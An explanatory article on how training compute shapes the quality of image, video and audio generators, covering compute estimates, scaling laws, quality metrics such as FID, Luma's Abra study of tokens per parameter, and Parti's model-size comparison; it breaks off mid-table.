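# How training compute affects the capabilities of image, video and audio generation models

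## How these models are trained, and how compute and quality are measured

Generators of images, video and audio (speech, music and other sound) are neural networks that usually work from a written description. A model's size is its number of parameters, the values that training adjusts. Training runs a large collection of examples through the network and changes the parameters slightly after each batch to bring the network's predictions closer to the data. Training compute is the total amount of arithmetic this takes. It is measured in floating-point operations, or FLOP, each of which is a single calculation such as an addition or multiplication.

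Around 2020, researchers working on text models found that performance improves smoothly with training compute, which lets developers forecast the performance of a large run from several small ones. It is harder to tell how much ten times more compute improves image, video and audio models, because there is no single agreed score for image quality and models trained with more compute are often newer in other respects too. Interpreting the evidence therefore requires knowing what the network processes, which operations the compute figure includes, and what each quality score measures.

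### Compressing pictures, video and sound

Most current generators do their main training on compressed representations rather than on pixels or sound waves. *Generative modelling in latent space* (Dieleman, 2025) describes the usual two-stage method. Developers first train an autoencoder, which consists of an encoder network that turns an image into a compact grid of numbers (the latents) and a decoder network that rebuilds the image from that grid. They then freeze the autoencoder and train the generator on latents alone. To make a new picture, the generator produces new latents and the decoder converts them to pixels in a single pass.

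In Dieleman's worked example, the encoder reduces a 256×256 colour image from 196,608 numbers to 8,192 (a 32×32 grid with 8 numbers in each cell), which is 24 times fewer. Autoencoder training usually penalises differences in pixel values between the original and rebuilt images, but that penalty alone gives blurry results because fine detail is only a small share of the signal. Developers therefore add a penalty for differences in the features that a separate vision network extracts, and another from a network trained to distinguish rebuilt images from originals.

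Images can be compressed this much because people do not notice most of what a digital image records. In Dieleman's example of a dog in a field, a viewer would not notice if every blade of grass lay differently, but would immediately notice a similar change to the dog's eyes. Rombach, Blattmann and colleagues (2021) pointed out in *High-Resolution Image Synthesis with Latent Diffusion Models*, the work behind the Stable Diffusion image models, that a model working on pixels has to process this imperceptible detail too. The strongest such models of the time took between 150 and 1,000 days to train on a single graphics chip.

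For video, the encoder can also merge neighbouring frames, which are mostly alike. Sound has one dimension, time, so its latents form a sequence rather than a grid. Dieleman judged the methods for both media less settled than those for images, and noted that audio developers more often reuse a representation from a network built for another purpose.

### Two ways to train the generator

A diffusion model learns to remove noise. Nichol and Dhariwal (2021), in *Improved Denoising Diffusion Probabilistic Models*, set out the procedure for pixels, and it carries over to latents unchanged. For each training example x, the training program picks a noise level t at random, draws a fresh set of random numbers ε of the same shape as x, and mixes the two:

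xₜ = √āₜ · x + √(1 − āₜ) · ε

The constant āₜ falls from nearly 1 to nearly 0 as the noise level rises, taking the mixture from an almost clean example to almost pure noise. The network receives the mixture and the noise level, usually with a caption, and outputs an estimate of ε. The loss, the error that training tries to reduce, is the squared difference between the estimate and the true ε. To generate an example, the program starts from pure noise and removes a little of the estimated noise at each step. Nichol and Dhariwal trained with 4,000 noise levels but found that 100 removal steps gave nearly the best images. In flow matching, a close variant, the network estimates the direction that leads from noise to data. Here, "diffusion model" covers both.

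An autoregressive model treats an image, clip or recording as a sequence of tokens and generates it one token at a time, predicting each from the ones before it. The encoder usually chooses each token from a fixed list of symbols. The network assigns a probability to every symbol on the list, and the loss is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave the symbol that actually came next. The loss is therefore close to zero when the network confidently predicts the right symbol and large when it confidently predicts a wrong one. Henighan, Kaplan and colleagues (2020) prepared video this way in *Scaling Laws for Autoregressive Generative Modeling*. Each frame of 64×64 pixels became 256 tokens from a list of 4,096 symbols, so a clip of 16 frames became a sequence of 4,096 tokens.

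Diffusion models that use a transformer, the network design that also underlies language models, process tokens too. In *Scalable Diffusion Models with Transformers*, Peebles and Xie (2022) compressed a 256×256-pixel image to a 32×32 grid of latents and cut the grid into patches of 2×2 cells, which gave 256 tokens. Halving the width and height of each patch gives four times as many tokens and requires at least four times as much computation per image, while the parameter count barely changes. A developer can therefore use more compute on the same images without a bigger model. Because a token may cover far more of an image in one system than in another, token counts are not directly comparable across systems.

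### Counting training compute

Few developers publish the exact number of operations in a training run, so most compute figures rely on an estimate that *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, 2020) derived for transformers. The estimate uses N, the number of parameters, and D, the number of tokens processed in training, where a repeated token counts each time.

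1. Nearly every parameter is a weight in a matrix, and each weight acts once on each token, with one multiplication and one addition. Running the network forward therefore costs about 2N FLOP per token.
2. Training must then work out how the loss would change if each parameter changed. This backward pass costs about twice as much as the forward pass, or 4N.
3. The sum is 6N per token. Over D tokens, the training compute is C = 6ND.

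A model with 70 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion training tokens thus takes about 6 × (7 × 10¹⁰) × (1.4 × 10¹²), or 5.9 × 10²³ FLOP. *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues, 2022) compares this formula with a fuller count for six language models of 73 million to 6.8 billion parameters. The fuller count was between 0.99 and 1.10 times the formula's estimate.

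In a mixture-of-experts model, each token uses only some of the parameters, so N should count only these active parameters. A model with 100 billion parameters, of which 10 billion are active, takes about as much compute per token as an ordinary model with 10 billion. Older image generators used convolutional networks, whose compute must be counted differently because they apply the same weights at many positions in the picture. One that Nichol and Dhariwal trained had 120 million parameters but needed about 39 billion FLOP for a single forward pass on a 64×64 image, far more than one would estimate from its parameter count.

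The formula also leaves out attention, the operation by which each token in a transformer uses information from the others. The compute attention needs per token grows with the length of the sequence. In the derivation by Kaplan and colleagues, attention adds a fraction s/12w to the compute of the forward pass, where s is the sequence length and w is the model's width (how many numbers it holds for each token). With 1,024 tokens of text and a width of 4,096, that is 2%, which is why text researchers ignore it. With a video of 100,000 tokens and the same width, attention takes twice as much compute as everything else combined. The fuller count by Hoffmann and colleagues includes a second attention step of the same size, which doubles both figures. For long video, 6ND can therefore underestimate compute by a factor of three to five. Designs that restrict each token to part of the sequence reduce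 this error, and Henighan and colleagues used one for their images and video.

The 6ND formula also omits the compute used to train the autoencoder and to run its encoder on every training example. It omits fine-tuning too, the further training on selected material or on people's preferences that often follows the main run. Fine-tuning tends to take little compute compared with the main run, but it can change how much people like the output. Someone comparing two finished products by their 6ND figures may therefore attribute to compute an improvement that came from fine-tuning on a few thousand well-chosen pictures.

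### Scaling laws and the rule of 20 tokens per parameter

A scaling law is a fitted formula that predicts a model's loss from its size, its data or its compute. Researchers usually measure validation loss, the average prediction error on data that they held out of training, because a model can memorise what it trains on. The most widely used form comes from Hoffmann and colleagues:

L = E + A/Nᵃ + B/Dᵇ

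E is the irreducible loss, which would remain however large the model and its training data were. For text, it corresponds to the unpredictability of language, since many words could reasonably come next. A/Nᵃ is the penalty for a model of limited size, and B/Dᵇ is the penalty for limited training data. From more than 400 language models, Hoffmann and colleagues estimated E = 1.69, A = 406.4, B = 410.7, a = 0.34 and b = 0.28. Because the exponents are small, doubling the model's size removes only 21% of the size penalty, and doubling the data only 18% of the data penalty.

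The fitted law explains why two models trained with similar amounts of compute can differ in quality. Putting in the sizes of Gopher and Chinchilla, two language models from DeepMind, gives the following.

| | Gopher | Chinchilla |
|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 280 billion | 70 billion |
| Training tokens | 300 billion | 1.4 trillion |
| Compute (6ND) | 5.0 × 10²³ FLOP | 5.9 × 10²³ FLOP |
| Size penalty, A/Nᵃ | 0.05 | 0.08 |
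| Data penalty, B/Dᵇ | 0.25 | 0.16 |
| Predicted loss | 1.99 | 1.94 |

Gopher was too large for its compute budget. Chinchilla, a quarter as large, scored 67.6% on MMLU, a broad set of exam questions, compared with 60.0% for Gopher.

Hoffmann and colleagues measured the best split of compute between model size and training data directly, by comparing models of many sizes at nine fixed budgets between 6 × 10¹⁸ and 3 × 10²¹ FLOP. They trained each model on as many tokens as its budget allowed, so larger models saw less data. Within each budget, the final loss was lowest at an intermediate, compute-optimal size, because smaller models lacked capacity and larger ones lacked training. Across the nine budgets, the results showed that model size and data should grow at almost the same rate, each by about three times for every tenfold increase in compute. That works out at about 20 tokens per parameter.

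This well-known number is uncertain. When the same researchers fitted the formula above instead of reading the lowest point off each curve, they estimated that a model of 67 billion parameters is best trained on about 61 tokens per parameter. Kaplan and colleagues had earlier concluded that most new compute should go into model size, with a model 5.5 times larger and only 1.8 times more data for each tenfold increase in compute. Hoffmann and colleagues traced part of the disagreement to the learning-rate schedule, which sets how fast the parameters change over a run. Kaplan and colleagues had not matched the schedule to the length of each run, which made short training look worse than it was. Training details like this can also shift the apparent optimum by a wide margin in studies of image or video models.

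A compute-optimal model is also the cheapest to train for a given quality, but developers often have other priorities. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) gives the example of LLaMA-3 8B, a language model trained on about 1,900 tokens per parameter. Meta spent more on training to get a small model that is cheap to run. The best ratio of tokens to parameters also differs between training methods. *Training Optimal Large Diffusion Language Models* (2025) repeated the fixed-compute comparison on models that generate text by diffusion. At 1.1 × 10²³ FLOP, the best choice was 15 billion parameters and 1.2 trillion tokens, or 80 tokens per parameter. The Abra study estimated the best ratio for image generators at about 200.

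Henighan and colleagues ran the first broad test outside text, training autoregressive models on about 100 million web images and 100 hours of video, as well as on captioned images and mathematics problems. In every medium, the loss was the sum of a constant and a reducible part that fell as a power of compute. The exponent was 0.19 for images shrunk to 8×8 pixels, 0.10 at 32×32, and 0.14 for video. For video, ten times more compute therefore removes 28% of the reducible loss. The total loss falls by much less. At the scale of one petaflop-day (8.64 × 10¹⁹ FLOP), their fitted formula gives a drop from about 1.17 to 1.11. The best model size grew with compute to the power of about 0.7 in all media. This agrees with Kaplan and colleagues but predates the correction by Hoffmann and colleagues, so the study's loss curves have held up better than its advice on how to divide compute between model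 size and data.

### Measuring the quality of the output

People do not look at losses, so researchers also score the pictures themselves. The standard automatic score is the Fréchet Inception Distance, or FID. A researcher generates a large set of images, commonly 50,000, and passes them through Inception-V3, an image-recognition network, which turns each image into a list of features. Real images go through the same network. The researcher then summarises each set by the average μ of its features and by their covariance Σ (how they vary together), and computes

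FID = |μ₁ − μ₂|² + Tr(Σ₁ + Σ₂ − 2(Σ₁Σ₂)^½)

where Tr is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. A lower number means that the generated set resembles the real one more closely. FID describes a set and never a single image. The Fréchet Video Distance, or FVD, applies the same calculation to features from a network that recognises actions in video, so unnatural motion raises it as well as poor frames.

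Nichol and Dhariwal used FID to measure how compute affects diffusion models. They trained networks of four sizes on ImageNet, a collection of labelled photographs, at 64×64 pixels. FID fell roughly as a power law in training compute. Validation loss fitted a power law less well. They called the results preliminary.

FID has known faults. *The FID Lottery* (Dufour, Efros and Pérez, 2026) collects earlier findings that the way software resizes or compresses images can change FID as much as a claimed advance does, and that FID underrates diffusion models compared with human judgments. FID also depends on the number of images generated. Nichol and Dhariwal's scores dropped by about 2 points when they generated more samples.

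*The FID Lottery* measures how much FID varies by chance between training runs. A run's random "seed" determines the starting values of the parameters, the order of the data and the noise in each step. Dufour and colleagues trained the same diffusion model 25 times with different seeds and scored each copy on ten separate sets of generated images. The scores ranged from 33.59 to 35.69. FID varied 3.2 times more between training runs than between sets of images from one model. Researchers' usual error bars cover only the variation between image sets, so they are much too narrow. The standard deviation between training runs was about 1.3% of the average score. It stayed between roughly 1% and 2% for all four model sizes and at every stage of training, so larger models and longer runs did not make the score more reliable. Dufour and colleagues advise treating any gap below about 2% as inconclusive.

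Variation between random seeds can also look like a saving in compute. For the largest of the four models, the best seed scored as well after 1 million training steps as the worst seed did after 2 million. If a paper reports from a single run that a recipe is 1.3 times more efficient, the seed could account for the whole gain. These figures come from one family of models trained on one set of photographs. Other systems may vary more or less, but hardly anyone trains a large video model 25 times to measure the variation.

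Human judgment is the alternative. In an arena, people see two outputs for the same prompt, without knowing which models made them, and choose the better one. The votes yield an Elo rating for each model, a system borrowed from chess. If model 1 has rating R₁ and model 2 has rating R₂, the expected share of votes for model 1 is

P = 1 / (1 + 10^((R₂ − R₁)/400))

Under arena Elo, two models with equal ratings are each expected to win 50% of their matchups. A model with a 50-point lead is expected to win 57%, rising to 64% at 100 points, 76% at 200 and 91% at 400. Only rating differences within the same arena are meaningful, because ratings depend on the competing models, the prompts and the voters. A rating also reflects the finished product, including its fine-tuning, so arena Elo is a good guide to user preferences but is poorly suited to isolating the effect of training compute.

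Loss is easy to compute, precise and closely tied to training compute, but a lower loss need not mean a better picture. The clearest demonstration again comes from Nichol and Dhariwal, who trained the same network for 1.5 million steps with each of two training objectives. One version reached a loss of 3.53 bits per dimension (the average number of bits needed to encode each colour value of a pixel) and an FID of 40.1. The other had a slightly worse loss, 3.57, but a much better FID, 19.2. Their breakdown of the loss suggests why. Most of it comes from the lowest noise levels, where the only thing left to predict is detail too fine to see.

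Losses also stop being comparable when the autoencoder changes. Dieleman points out that latents are easiest to predict when they contain no information. If an encoder discarded the whole image, the generator could reach a perfect loss without producing a useful image. Two losses are comparable only if the models share an autoencoder, a training objective and a set of test data.

The link is much stronger within such a fixed setup, and Meta's developers reported that validation loss correlated with human ratings for their Movie Gen video model. Models can still make real gains when their loss has almost stopped falling. Henighan and colleagues retrained their image generators to name the object in a picture, and accuracy kept improving with model size well past the point where the generative loss had flattened. This suggests that the last small reductions in loss reflect much of what a model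 learns about the objects in a picture.

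## Image models: the Abra study and the work before it

### Compute per image

Peebles and Xie introduced the diffusion transformer (DiT) in 2022 and used it to test whether an image generator gains more from extra parameters or from more computation on each image. They trained 12 models on ImageNet, combining four network sizes with three patch sizes. Smaller patches produce more tokens and so require more compute. Across the 12 models, one forward pass took between 0.36 and 118.6 billion operations. They trained each model for 400,000 steps on batches of 256 images. The table gives each model's FID, with its compute per forward pass in brackets, in billions of operations.

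| Parameters | 8×8 patches | 4×4 patches | 2×2 patches |
|---|---|---|---|
| 33 million | 153.6 (0.4) | 100.4 (1.4) | 68.4 (6.1) |
| 130 million | 122.7 (1.4) | 68.4 (5.6) | 43.5 (23.0) |
| 458 million | 118.9 (5.0) | 45.6 (19.7) | 23.3 (80.7) |
| 675 million | 106.4 (7.4) | 43.0 (29.1) | 19.5 (118.6) |

The smallest network's FID improved from 153.6 to 68.4 without any added parameters. With 2×2 patches, it matched a network four times its size that used 4×4 patches and about the same compute. Peebles and Xie concluded that compute per forward pass matters more than size. One exception was the network with 458 million parameters and 8×8 patches. It used almost as much compute as those two models, but its FID was 118.9, so extra compute helped little when each token covered so much of the image.

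The network's design also affected image quality. Peebles and Xie compared several ways of feeding the noise level and the image's category into the largest network. At almost identical compute, FID ranged from 35.2 for the weakest design to 19.5 for the best, a gap roughly equal to the effect of tripling compute elsewhere in the table. Longer training gave diminishing returns. Increasing training from 400,000 to 2.35 million steps lowered the best model's FID from 19.5 to 10.7, but continuing to 7 million steps lowered it only to 9.6. A smaller network could not catch up by using more compute per generated image. The 458-million-parameter network used five times as much per image as the largest one and still scored worse, 25.9 against 23.7.

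All 12 models were trained on the same roughly 1.3 million photographs for the same number of steps, so this comparison does not show how to divide a budget between a larger model and more data.

### The first law for dividing the budget

Liang, He and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Diffusion Transformers*, took up that problem with the fixed-budget method that Hoffmann and colleagues had used for text. They chose six budgets between 10¹⁷ and 6 × 10¹⁸ FLOP and trained models of many sizes at each. The data were 108 million captioned web images, with new captions written by a vision-language model. For each budget they fitted a parabola to the losses and took its lowest point as the optimum. The optima followed two power laws in compute C, one for parameters N and one for tokens D:

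N = 0.0009 · C^0.568

D = 186.9 · C^0.432

With ten times as much compute, the model should thus be 3.7 times as large and train on 2.7 times as much data. Model size should grow faster than data, but by a smaller margin than Kaplan and colleagues had found for text. When both grew in these proportions, each tenfold increase in compute lowered the loss by 6% and FID by 42%. This variant of FID uses features from CLIP, a network trained to match pictures with captions.

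Liang and colleagues then tested the laws at 1.5 × 10²¹ FLOP, 250 times the largest budget they had used to fit them. They trained a model of the size the formula gave, 958 million parameters, and its loss and FID were both close to the forecast. This is good evidence that small runs can be used to forecast the loss of a large one, but weak evidence for the split between model size and data, because they trained only one model at the large budget. A model half or twice the size might have done as well or better.

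### How Luma AI built the Abra models

The most thorough study so far came in August 2026 from Luma AI, a company that develops image and video generators. In *ABRA*, Chickering, Lin and colleagues (2026) trained six flow-matching transformers with 60 million to 2 billion parameters, using about 10¹⁹ to 10²² FLOP. They kept as much as possible constant across the models, which all used the same frozen autoencoder and the same frozen language model for processing captions. The autoencoder and a folding step turned a 512×512-pixel image into 1,024 tokens. The parameter and FLOP counts exclude the language model. The images came from DataComp-1B, a public collection of web pictures, and open vision-language models wrote new captions for them, some long and some short.

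Larger networks usually need different learning rates from small ones, and tuning each size separately would have taken too much compute. Chickering and colleagues relied on μP, a set of rules for adjusting a network's starting values and learning rates as it grows, so that the best settings for a small network stay best for a large one. *Scaling Diffusion Transformers Efficiently via μP* (Zheng, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) had already extended μP from ordinary transformers to diffusion transformers. The Luma team confirmed that one learning rate suited the three smallest models, then used it for the rest without further tuning. They also doubled the batch size whenever they doubled the number of parameters, which kept every run at 180,000 to 200,000 steps.

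Each model processed 400 image tokens per parameter during training, well past the expected optimum. Because the learning rate stayed constant, a checkpoint saved halfway through a run is equivalent to the end of a run half as long. Six runs could therefore replace hundreds, without the mismatch between learning-rate schedule and run length that had distorted the results of Kaplan and colleagues.

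Noise in the loss was a bigger obstacle than it is for text. In the 250-million-parameter run, the loss varied between batches by four to seven times as much as it improved over 10,000 steps. Chickering and colleagues therefore averaged each model's parameters over recent steps and measured the averaged model's loss on 100,000 evaluation samples.

### Two hundred tokens per parameter

To find the best ratio of tokens to parameters, they tried many ratios. For each one, they looked up every model's loss (L) and compute (C) when its run reached that ratio, and fitted a curve of the form L = A · C^(−α) + β. At any given compute budget, the best ratio is the one whose curve has the lowest loss.

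The best ratio was close to 200 training tokens per parameter at all but the smallest compute budgets, ten times the usual figure for text. Model size should grow as C^0.495 and data as C^0.505, where C is training compute, so with ten times more compute, both should be about three times larger.

The estimate is robust to changes of method. Chickering and colleagues left the 60-million-parameter model out of the main fit because it did not follow the others' trend, and including it lowers the estimate from 199 to 186. Most other fitting procedures gave 192 to 202, and dropping any one of the remaining models gave 188 to 207. Fitting the noisy training loss instead of the evaluation loss raised the estimate to 227. Evaluation noise alone gives a 68% interval of 180 to 270, so the agreement between methods overstates the estimate's precision. All of these uncertainties are far smaller than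 the tenfold gap between this estimate and the one for text models.

All six models, however, come from one developer and one recipe. Chickering and colleagues expect the optimum to change with the text encoder, the autoencoder and perhaps the way batches grow. The autoencoder matters especially because it determines how much of an image each token covers. Chimera, a separate study done at the same time, also found that image diffusion models need more data than language models. Chickering and colleagues also cite work on models that predict images pixel by pixel, without diffusion, which found an optimum of 200 to 400 tokens per parameter. Diffusion models of text did best at about 80. Both the medium and the training method may therefore raise the need for data.

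### Training for too long or not long enough

Chickering and colleagues also compared models with the same training compute to measure how much the loss rises when a small model is trained past its compute-optimal point. A model trained on twice the optimal number of tokens per parameter had a loss less than 0.5% above that of the best model. With fewer tokens per parameter than optimal, the loss rose so steeply that they call undertraining "catastrophic". They advise anyone unsure of the optimum to train a smaller model on more data.

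The small penalty matters more than it seems to, because the loss of these models falls slowly as compute increases. On the study's fitted curve, a thousandfold increase in compute, from 10¹⁹ to 10²² FLOP, lowers the loss by only 9%. A penalty of 0.5% would therefore cancel the benefit of about 40% more compute, and a penalty of 0.2% would cancel the benefit of about 15% more.

The comparison with text also depends on how much compute lowers the loss in each medium. In one published set of language models, doubling the optimal ratio raised the largest model's loss by about 4%, nearly 20 times the increase for Abra. But the formula of Hoffmann and colleagues predicts that the same thousandfold increase in compute lowers a text model's loss by about 28%. Relative to the improvement from compute in each medium, the penalty for text is closer to six times the penalty for images, so image models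 are still less sensitive to the ratio.

The experiments also do not establish how far the loss could eventually fall. The fitted irreducible loss is 0.005 if the smallest model is excluded and 0.387 if it is included, which is about two-thirds of the loss at 10²² FLOP. The two fitted curves nearly coincide over the compute budgets Luma tested, so the data cannot distinguish between them.

### A worked example

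Suppose a developer has 10²² FLOP and wants to train an image generator at 512×512 pixels.

1. At 200 tokens per parameter, D = 200N. Putting this into C = 6ND gives C = 1,200N².
2. The model size is N = √(10²² / 1,200), or about 2.9 billion parameters.
3. The data come to 200 × 2.9 billion, or about 5.8 × 10¹¹ tokens.
4. At 1,024 tokens per image, that is some 560 million images, counting repeats.

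A developer who followed the rule for text models of 20 tokens per parameter would instead train a model of about 9 billion parameters on about 180 million images. According to the Abra results, that model would be badly undertrained. It would also need about three times as much compute to generate each image.

The example uses the simple 6ND estimate. Chickering and colleagues counted operations in more detail and found about 1.5 times as many, partly because attention adds a meaningful amount of computation at these sizes. Their fitted law therefore gives a smaller model for 10²² FLOP, with about 2.3 billion parameters. Both model sizes are slightly above that of the largest model they trained.

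Few developers have 560 million different images of good quality, and Luma's training mix held only 100 million. The 2-billion-parameter model had therefore trained on each image almost four times at the optimum and nearly eight times by the end of its run. The smaller models trained on most images once or not at all. If repetition had hurt the largest models, it would have distorted the estimated optimum. A result from Liang and colleagues gives some reason to think repetition did no harm. If their billion-parameter model used the same 108 million images as their small runs, it trained on each about six times and still reached its predicted loss.

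### Each quality score has its own optimum

Chickering and colleagues repeated the analysis with several quality scores, using the best guidance strength for each model and score. Guidance is a standard technique in which the generator makes one estimate with the caption and one without it, then exaggerates the difference between them. Stronger guidance makes pictures follow their captions more closely but moves them further from the natural range of the data. The best strength fell as models grew and as they trained longer, and it differed between scores, so comparing the models at one fixed strength would have ranked them wrongly.

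KID compares the same Inception features as FID but uses a different statistical distance. CLIPScore measures how well a picture matches its caption according to CLIP. CMMD measures the distance between the CLIP features of generated and real images. The last column of the table is calculated from the exponents the team fitted.

| Measure | Network that supplies the features | Best tokens per parameter | Change in the best ratio for ten times more compute |
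|---|---|---|---|
| Loss | none | about 200 | about zero |
| FID | Inception | 182 | +32% |
| KID | Inception | 257 | +32% |
| CLIPScore | CLIP | 153 | −11% |
| CMMD | CLIP | 294 | −28% |

All of these scores improved predictably with compute, but the best way to divide compute between model size and data depends on the score. Data should grow faster than the model when judged by FID or KID, but more slowly when judged by CLIPScore or CMMD.

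The loss formula of Hoffmann and colleagues shows how this can happen. Suppose a quality score has the same two penalties, A/Nᵃ for model size and B/Dᵇ for data. At a fixed budget, the total penalty is lowest when a · A/Nᵃ = b · B/Dᵇ, and the best ratio of tokens to parameters then grows as C^((a−b)/(a+b)). If a is greater than b, enlarging the model reduces its penalty faster than adding data reduces the other, so the shortage of data becomes the main problem at large budgets and the best ratio rises. The ratio falls if a is less than b. To match the +0.12 exponent that the team fitted for FID, a would have to be about 1.3 times b, and for CMMD about three-quarters of b. The constants A and B set the level of the best ratio, so FID and KID can share a trend but differ in level.

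Different features plausibly have different penalties, because Inception was trained to sort photographs into categories and CLIP to match pictures with captions, so they respond to different properties of an image. The network that supplies the features seems to determine the direction of the trend but not the level, since CLIPScore and CMMD both use CLIP but their optima differ by almost a factor of two.

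These individual optima are less reliable than the figure for the loss. They are based on five models, each with a single run in the three largest sizes, and FID varies by a percent or more between runs by chance alone. Where the curve around an optimum is nearly flat, this variation can shift its lowest point a long way.

None of the scores is a human rating. Liang and colleagues did score their images with two networks trained to predict people's preferences, and with GenEval, an automatic test of whether a picture contains the requested objects in the right number, colour and position. These scores also improved as power laws in compute, but neither team asked people to compare pictures. Luma also did no fine-tuning, so the ratio of 200 is a rule for the main training run. Nobody has shown that it gives the pictures people like best, or the largest gains in visible skills such as spelling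 and composition.

### Recognising images and generating them

A network that learns to remove noise from pictures also learns to recognise what they show. Chickering and colleagues measured this with a linear probe. They froze each Abra model, passed noisy ImageNet photographs through it, and recorded the activity of its internal layers. They then trained a linear classifier to name the main object from those recordings alone. Because the classifier is so simple, its accuracy reflects how clearly the frozen model already separates kinds of object.

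Recognition accuracy rose predictably with compute, but the best number of tokens per parameter was far lower for recognition than for generation. At the study's budgets, the best model for recognition alone is therefore larger and trained for a shorter time. The best ratio for recognition rose steadily with compute, while the ratio for generation stayed near 200 tokens per parameter. Extrapolating to five times their largest budget, Chickering and colleagues estimate that the two ratios would meet at about 5 × 10²² FLOP and 6 billion parameters.

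The probes worked best on middle layers and at a fairly high noise level, about 0.7 on a scale where 1 is pure noise. That much noise hides texture and fine edges but leaves an object's overall shape visible. A generator must handle every noise level, including the low ones where only detail remains to be predicted. When the team divided the loss by noise level, each part followed a scaling law with its own exponent. The loss stopped improving early at some levels and kept improving at others. If recognition depends mainly on a few of these levels and generation on all of them, the two need not share an optimum. This explanation fits the results, though the study did not test it directly.

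### Higher resolution needs more tokens but fewer images

Chickering and colleagues also trained the models with 120, 250 and 500 million parameters at four resolutions. The first two columns of the table below give their results. The other columns are derived from the number of tokens per image for a model with 1 billion parameters.

| Image size in pixels | Best tokens per parameter | Tokens per image | Images for 1 billion parameters | Compute (6ND) |
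|---|---|---|---|---|
| 256×256 | 165 | 256 | 640 million | 1.0 × 10²¹ FLOP |
| 384×384 | 202 | 576 | 350 million | 1.2 × 10²¹ FLOP |
| 512×512 | 235 | 1,024 | 230 million | 1.4 × 10²¹ FLOP |
| 768×768 | 247 | 2,304 | 110 million | 1.5 × 10²¹ FLOP |

A patch from a high-resolution picture covers a smaller part of the scene and is more like its neighbours, so the model learns less from each token. The best ratio therefore rises with resolution. But the number of tokens per image rises much faster, so the model needs only about a sixth as many images at 768 pixels as at 256. A developer training at high resolution on a limited collection of large pictures will therefore run out of compute before images.

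The estimate for 512 pixels is 235 here but about 200 in the main study. Smaller models gave less reliable fits, and the team had to assume that model size and data grow equally. The upward trend across four resolutions is more convincing than any single estimate, and the difference between 235 and 247 is too small to mean much.

### How many different images a model needs

The Abra ratio counts every token processed, whether or not the model has seen the image before. In *Information-Theoretic Scaling Laws for Generative Diffusion Training*, Pai, Stančević and colleagues (2026) varied the number of different images. They trained convolutional diffusion models of four sizes, from 6.7 to 83 million parameters, on sets of 10 to 100,000 ImageNet images shrunk to 64×64 pixels. For each combination of model size and set size, they trained four models on separately drawn sets.

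They then measured how much a generated picture reveals about which model produced it. They call this quantity model information and define it as the mutual information I(Φ; X) between the trained model Φ and a picture X that it generates. The value is high for models that copy their training images, because their pictures can be traced to the training set. It is close to zero if models have learned the general pattern of the data and so produce much the same range of pictures whichever images they trained on.

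For every model size, the value stayed high for small training sets, dropped around a critical number of images, and then declined in inverse proportion to the size of the set. The critical number was 350 images for the smallest model and 836 for the largest, so a model 12 times larger could memorise only about 2.4 times as many images. About half the generated pictures were copies when the training set was a quarter of the critical size, and almost none were when it was slightly larger than the critical size.

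FID (lower is better) fell, rose and then fell again as the training set grew. It fell while the models were copying, because a larger set of copied photographs covers more of the real variety. It rose when copying stopped, because the first original pictures were blurry. For the largest model, it dropped from 59.9 with 4,000 images to 33.3 with 100,000.

Pai and colleagues used results from the three smaller model sizes to predict how the largest model would do on 250,000 images. Both the model size and the number of images were outside the range they had fitted. They correctly predicted that the model would copy nothing. They forecast an FID of 33.5, and the model did better, at 28.5. The theory helped less in predicting FID than in predicting copying, since a plain regression on model size and number of images predicted FID almost as accurately.

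Some of the gains from more images come from more compute. Each model trained for at least 200 passes over its images, so the run on 100,000 images had about 16 times as many steps as the run on 4,000. The slow growth of the critical number is the result that applies most readily to large generators. If the same trend held up to 2 billion parameters, the critical number would be about 2,500 images, far below Luma's 100 million. That is a long extrapolation from small models and tiny pictures, and a model might still copy an image that occurs many times in its training data.

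### Why Abra and the earlier study disagree

Liang and colleagues found that model size should grow faster than data, while Chickering and colleagues found that the two should grow at the same rate. The studies differ mainly in this trend, and their laws give similar results at moderate budgets. For 10²² FLOP, the older law gives 2.8 billion parameters, compared with 2.9 billion in the worked example. At 1.5 × 10²¹ FLOP, it gives about 270 tokens per parameter, but Liang and colleagues counted all the tokens in each sample, which had 256 for the image, 120 for text and one for the noise level. Counting only image tokens, their ratio is about 185, close to Abra's 165 at the same 256-pixel resolution.

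The range of model sizes is probably part of the reason. At the budgets Liang and colleagues used for their fit, their formula gives a best model size of 4 to 42 million parameters. These models are all smaller than the 60-million-parameter model that Chickering and colleagues excluded because it did not follow the trend of the larger ones. The older law may be correct for small models but predict the wrong trend for large ones.

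Training settings could have biased the older result in the same direction. Liang and colleagues used one learning rate and one batch size for every model and budget. At 10¹⁷ FLOP, their 15-layer network received only about 250 updates, too few to show what a model of that size can do. They also smoothed the training loss in a way that overstates it early in a run, which affects short runs most. Both effects understate the performance of large models more at small budgets than at large ones, so the best model size appears to grow faster with budget than it really does. Liang and colleagues acknowledge that better-adapted settings could reduce the bias in their curves.

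Architecture also affects the exponents. When Liang and colleagues fed the caption to the network through separate attention layers instead of mixing its tokens with the image's, the exponents moved to 0.54 for model size and 0.46 for data, closer to equal growth. No one has yet varied these factors one at a time, so how much each contributes is unknown.

The difference would matter for much larger runs. At 10²⁴ FLOP, the older law gives a model with 39 billion parameters, trained on about 75 image tokens per parameter, while a ratio of 200 tokens per parameter gives a model with 29 billion. If the penalties Luma measured also hold at that scale, the smaller model is the safer choice, because training too long does much less harm than stopping too early.

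## Spelling and composition in images: Parti and a bet on model size

FID ignores captions, so a model can score well while drawing something other than what the user asked for. Often the image contains the right objects but combines them wrongly. In these compositional errors, an object has the wrong colour or position, or an attribute appears on the wrong object. For example, a model asked for an astronaut holding a fox that wears lipstick may put the lipstick on the astronaut. Miscounted objects and misspelled signs are closely related errors, because they also break an exact instruction in a picture that otherwise looks fine.

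Image models made such errors constantly in 2022, and people disagreed about whether larger models would stop making them.

### Parti at four sizes

*Scaling Autoregressive Models for Content-Rich Text-to-Image Generation* (Yu, Xu and colleagues, 2022) compares four sizes of Parti, Google's autoregressive image generator. All four were trained on the same data, with the same encoder turning each 256×256 image into 1,024 tokens. Each model generated 16 images per prompt, and a separate network chose the best match. The training schedule had 450,000 steps of 8,192 images, or about 3.8 trillion image tokens. The compute figures in the table come from the 6ND formula and assume that all four models followed this schedule. The FID scores are for MS-COCO, a collection of captioned images of everyday scenes.

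| Parameters | Approximate training compute | FID |
|---|---|---|
| 350 million | 8 × 10²¹ FLOP | 14.10 |
| 750 million | 1.7 × 10²² FLOP | 10.71 |
| 3 billion | 7 × 10²² FLOP | 8.10 |
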